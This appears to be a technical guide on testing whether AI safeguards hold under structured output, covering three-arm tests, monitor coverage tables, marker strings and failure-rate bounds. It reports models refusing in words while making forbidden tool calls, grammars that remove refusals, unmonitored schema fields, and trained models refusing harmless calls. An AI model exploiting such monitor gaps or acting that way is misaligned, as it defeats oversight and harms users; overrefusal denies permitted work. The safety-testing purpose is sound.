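The help desk should start by reviewing its schema, because it has only one and the review eliminates a source of unread text. Drafting is worth the extra time for tickets that can trigger a refund or contain personal data, but is probably unnecessary for ordinary complaints. If the help desk runs its own model, it should save the token record from the beginning, even before it trusts the constraint cost enough to act on it. Engineers can't recover the feasible mass from finished tickets alone, and without the record they would have little evidence to examine if a ticket later turned out to be harmful.

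## Testing whether safeguards hold under structured output

A developer can use a token record to explain one ticket, but also needs to know how often the whole system fails. Researchers usually measure refusals in free chat, and a good result there doesn't by itself show that the same model will refuse as reliably when a schema constrains its output.

The clearest evidence comes from tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models in simulated workplaces, and all six sometimes refused a request in words while calling the forbidden tool. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave five open models matched versions of requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe call under ordinary prompting. The 10% figure is weak evidence of safety because that model,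 Command R 7B, called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

Sometimes the format makes little difference. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories swayed models' decisions to approve or deny a request. Switching between JSON and free text changed the effect by 0.2 percentage points. A developer therefore can't predict from chat results whether a schema will change a model's behavior, and has to test the model with the schema.

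### A test with three arms

Gupta and colleagues changed the available tools, the wording of the request and the form of the answer at the same time, so their results can't show how much each contributed. A safety test can run the same items under the three conditions from *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*: free text, requested format (the schema is in the prompt) and enforced format (the same prompt plus the mask).

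If *f*, *a* and *e* are the rates of unsafe outcomes in free text, with the format requested, and with it enforced, then

$$e - f = \underbrace{(a - f)}_{\text{effect of the request}} + \underbrace{(e - a)}_{\text{effect of the mask}}$$

Suppose the help desk measures 2%, 5% and 14%. The request adds 3 points and the mask adds 9, so the developer should first give the model a way to decline within the schema. If the request had added most of the increase, turning off the mask would help little, and drafting the answer in prose would work better.

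Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran these arms on 200 mathematics problems and measured accuracy, in percent.

| Model | Free text | Requested JSON | Enforced JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

The mask lowered Llama's score by 25 points and Qwen's by about one. *The Format Tax* attributed most of the loss to the request for structured output rather than to the mask, so neither study can be used to predict how much each would contribute to the loss in a new model.

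In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% in free text, although it normally scores about 92%. Verma had left thinking mode on, and the model reached the length limit before it answered. The same mistake would be harder to notice in a safety test, because an answer that stops early often looks harmless. All three arms should therefore use the same thinking mode and length limit, and the developer should report how many answers reached the limit. The serving software should also stay the same. Verma cites a 2026 survey in which jailbreak success rates varied by 8.9 points between engines running identical weights.

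Commercial services make it harder to isolate the mask's effect. Anthropic adds a system prompt to Claude along with the mask, so the measured effect would include both. Test software can also drop the mask without an obvious sign. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), when a provider rejected a request with a schema, the script retried it in plain JSON mode. That was reasonable for comparing data extraction, but in a safeguard test, results from such retries don't belong in the enforced arm.

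### Scoring refusals that break the format

Each response needs separate scores for safety and validity. *PhantomFill* (2026) tests whether models invent information to fill a required field. Claude Haiku avoided inventing information by writing prose instead of JSON in all 40 trials, and Claude Opus did so in 39 of 53. A test would count these answers as failures if it scored only format, and as successes if it scored only honesty.

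The test must also keep responses that it can't parse. Lyu and Rahmani could identify their eight failures as refusals or support messages because they didn't retry them or fill in default labels. The test must save errors too, because Anthropic lists some failed input checks as a type of refusal, and these return an error code.

### What a study of 44 models found

The three-arm design can follow *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026). Parikh gave 44 models 31 harmless prompts, such as "Name a tree", four times each. One version of each prompt asked for a single word, and another asked for the word in JSON. For "Pick a word", the most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% of answers to 64% in JSON, and the number of different answers fell from 52 to 36.

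Parikh then added enforcement for the 36 models whose providers supported it. Surprisal, measured in bits, is higher when a model's answers are less predictable from the other models' answers. It averaged 1.79 bits in chat, 1.56 when the prompt requested JSON and 1.53 when the service enforced it. The request therefore accounted for nearly all of the drop, and enforcement lowered surprisal by only another 0.03 bits.

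A developer who compared only the requested and enforced arms would have concluded that structured output barely affects the answers. Turning off the mask would not have restored the lost variety. Some answers also reversed completely, which the average does not show. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" in 20 chat trials but always did in JSON. XML had about the same average effect as JSON, while YAML and CSV had no reliable effect, so a developer should test the exact format the system will use.

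The chat version also required a one-word answer, so the study doesn't measure the change from full prose to JSON. Some providers enforced the schema with a real mask, while others only approximated one.

### Why refusals may behave differently

The schema in Parikh's test accepted any word, so once a model had started its JSON answer, the feasible mass (the probability on tokens the grammar allows) was probably close to 1, and the mask had little to remove. A strict grammar may allow no refusal at all. Suppose a model refuses 90% of bad requests in chat and 70% when the prompt asks for JSON, always in prose. If the enforced schema has no way to decline, the refusal rate falls to zero, with 20 points of the drop due to the JSON prompt and 70 to the mask.

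A mask can have a large effect even if it rarely intervenes. In *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025), the grammar blocked the model's first choice at 516 of 54,942 steps, less than 1%, yet constrained decoding raised the number of structurally acceptable outputs from 45 to 60 out of 60. A refusal may likewise depend on a single step, such as the first word of an apology.

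The request could also affect refusals in ways that don't show up when the model chooses between harmless words. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that describing tools in schema format instead of plain text weakened the model's internal refusal signal, and Chen and colleagues found weaker refusals on multiple-choice questions.

Enforcing a format can also make a system safer. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) had four models turn 300 restaurant orders into JSON, with the format either requested or enforced. The models were supposed to reject some orders, such as satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. Enforcement lowered the share of orders wrongly accepted from 13.3% to 8.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.0% to 41.7% for Gemma-2-2B. The share barely changed for the other two models. Enforcement may have done no harm here because the schema included a status for rejecting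 an order, which let the models decline within the grammar.

Li compared the arms order by order with McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which two arms disagree. Suppose the help desk runs 300 requests and the requested and enforced arms agree on 280. Of the other 20, 16 fail only with the mask and 4 fail only without it. If the mask had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.2% of the time. Pairing the items can reveal a difference that comparing the arms' overall failure rates might miss.

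### A coverage table for the ticket system

The three-arm test measures failures but doesn't show which safeguard missed them. To find out, the developer can build a coverage table with a row for every text field and a column for every safeguard. Each cell records whether the safeguard reads that field and whether it can stop the ticket if the field contains a problem.

The entries are separate because a monitor can read text without acting on it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode, which reports problems but takes no action. If a developer uses this mode for a trial and forgets to change it, the monitor will keep reporting problems without blocking any output.

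Suppose the help desk runs an open model with a strict grammar that gives it no way to decline. The prompt includes the schema, which now has a description of the summary field. The input monitor reads only the customer's message and can block it. The output monitor reads the finished ticket but only logs problems. An activation probe scores the tokens the sampler picks and can hold the ticket. Each cell below gives "reads / can stop".

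| Text | Input monitor | Output monitor | Refusal training | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Yes / Yes | No / No | Yes / No | No / No |
| Schema: field names | No / No | No / No | Yes / No | No / No |
| Schema: description | No / No | No / No | Yes / No | No / No |
| Schema: allowed categories | No / No | No / No | Yes / No | No / No |
| Ticket: field names | No / No | Yes / No | Yes / No | No / No |
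| Ticket: category | No / No | Yes / No | Yes / No | Yes / Yes |
| Ticket: summary | No / No | Yes / No | Yes / Partly | Yes / Yes |

Refusal training is rated "partly" for the summary because the model can write a refusal there, but the software will still file the ticket. No safeguard can block a ticket based on the schema's wording. The developer can fix this by sending the schema to the input monitor. The developer can also switch the output monitor to blocking, so that the probe is no longer the only protection against a bad summary. A single total, such as Bedrock's count of evaluated characters, wouldn't be enough to identify these gaps.

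### Checking the table with marker strings

The made-up-word test for input monitors can be extended to check the whole table. Antivirus software offers a precedent. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* provides a harmless 68-character file that antivirus programs should detect as if it were malware. For the help desk, the test has four steps:

1. Invent a different word for each row of the table, such as "zorvex" for the message and "quillop" for the description.
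2. Add the words to the monitor's list of blocked words, but set it to log them without blocking. According to AWS's *GuardrailWord*, Bedrock allows this setting for individual words.
3. Send harmless requests with one marker in one field at a time, and look for it in the log.
4. In a test copy of the system, switch the monitor to blocking and check whether the software still files the ticket.

The developer can place a marker in the ticket itself by using it as a field name, making it an allowed category, or asking the model to include it in the summary. One request should put a marker in text the monitor is known to read. If that marker is also missing from the log, the word list isn't working.

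A logged marker shows only that the word filter received the field, and other filters in the same product may receive different text. To test a topic filter, the developer could ban a harmless topic such as sailing and put a sentence about boats in each field. For an activation probe, the simplest check is to compare the positions it scored with the tokens in the output.

The markers should stay private. In 2025, Anthropic published a test string that made Claude's service return a refusal. Nick Frichette warns on the site Hacking the Cloud that such a string could end up in an application's stored conversations and make every later request fail. A private marker that the monitor only logs avoids this problem.

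### Counting false alarms

A system that blocks everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested whether training models on written refusals also made their tool calls safer. Three combinations of model and training method made somewhat safer tool calls and kept 94.9% to 99.0% of harmless calls. Two other models, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, which could have looked like success in a test without such requests.

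Each arm therefore needs ordinary requests as well. JSONSchemaBench is a useful source of schemas for these requests. Geng and colleagues collected the schemas from places such as function definitions (1,707 schemas), settings for the server-management software Kubernetes (1,064) and the Washington Post (125). About 60% come from GitHub, so a developer should sample each source separately to keep GitHub from dominating the result. The help desk should add its own past tickets, because a server configuration doesn't resemble a customer complaint.

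For each schema, the developer writes a harmless request and counts how often a monitor blocks it or the model refuses. A content-policy error on a harmless request is a safety alarm, but schema rejections and rate-limit errors are technical failures and should be recorded separately. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* recorded 245 genuine schema rejections, 132 of them due to limits on size or compilation. An earlier report of the same run gave a rejection rate of 62%, apparently because it included calls that had only hit a rate limit.

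The scoring rules that Gupta and colleagues used to detect unsafe tool calls also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model. With rules like these, a measured failure rate of 2% could come entirely from scoring errors, so someone should read the flagged outputs before reporting the rate.

### How much a clean result can show

Suppose the help desk sends 300 harmful test requests through the enforced arm and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

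$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The system could therefore still fail on about 1% of similar requests. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a sample contains no harmful outputs, the lower limit is zero, so the data also can't show that the model ever fails.

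An estimate of how often a safeguard fails should count only trials that could have failed. In Li's restaurant test, GPT-OSS 120B wrongly accepted none of the 300 orders under enforcement. But across all four models, wrong acceptances occurred in only five of the ten categories. Those five contain 150 orders, and with no wrong acceptances among them, the upper limit on GPT-OSS 120B's wrong-acceptance rate for such orders is about 2%.

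Repeating the same request adds less information than trying a new one. Sending thirty requests ten times each shows how consistently the model handles those thirty, but little about how it will handle a customer's next request. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent.

The calculation also assumes that future requests will resemble the test set, but an attacker looks for the cases that fail. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the ACM CCS security conference, reports vulnerabilities in language models with structured output.
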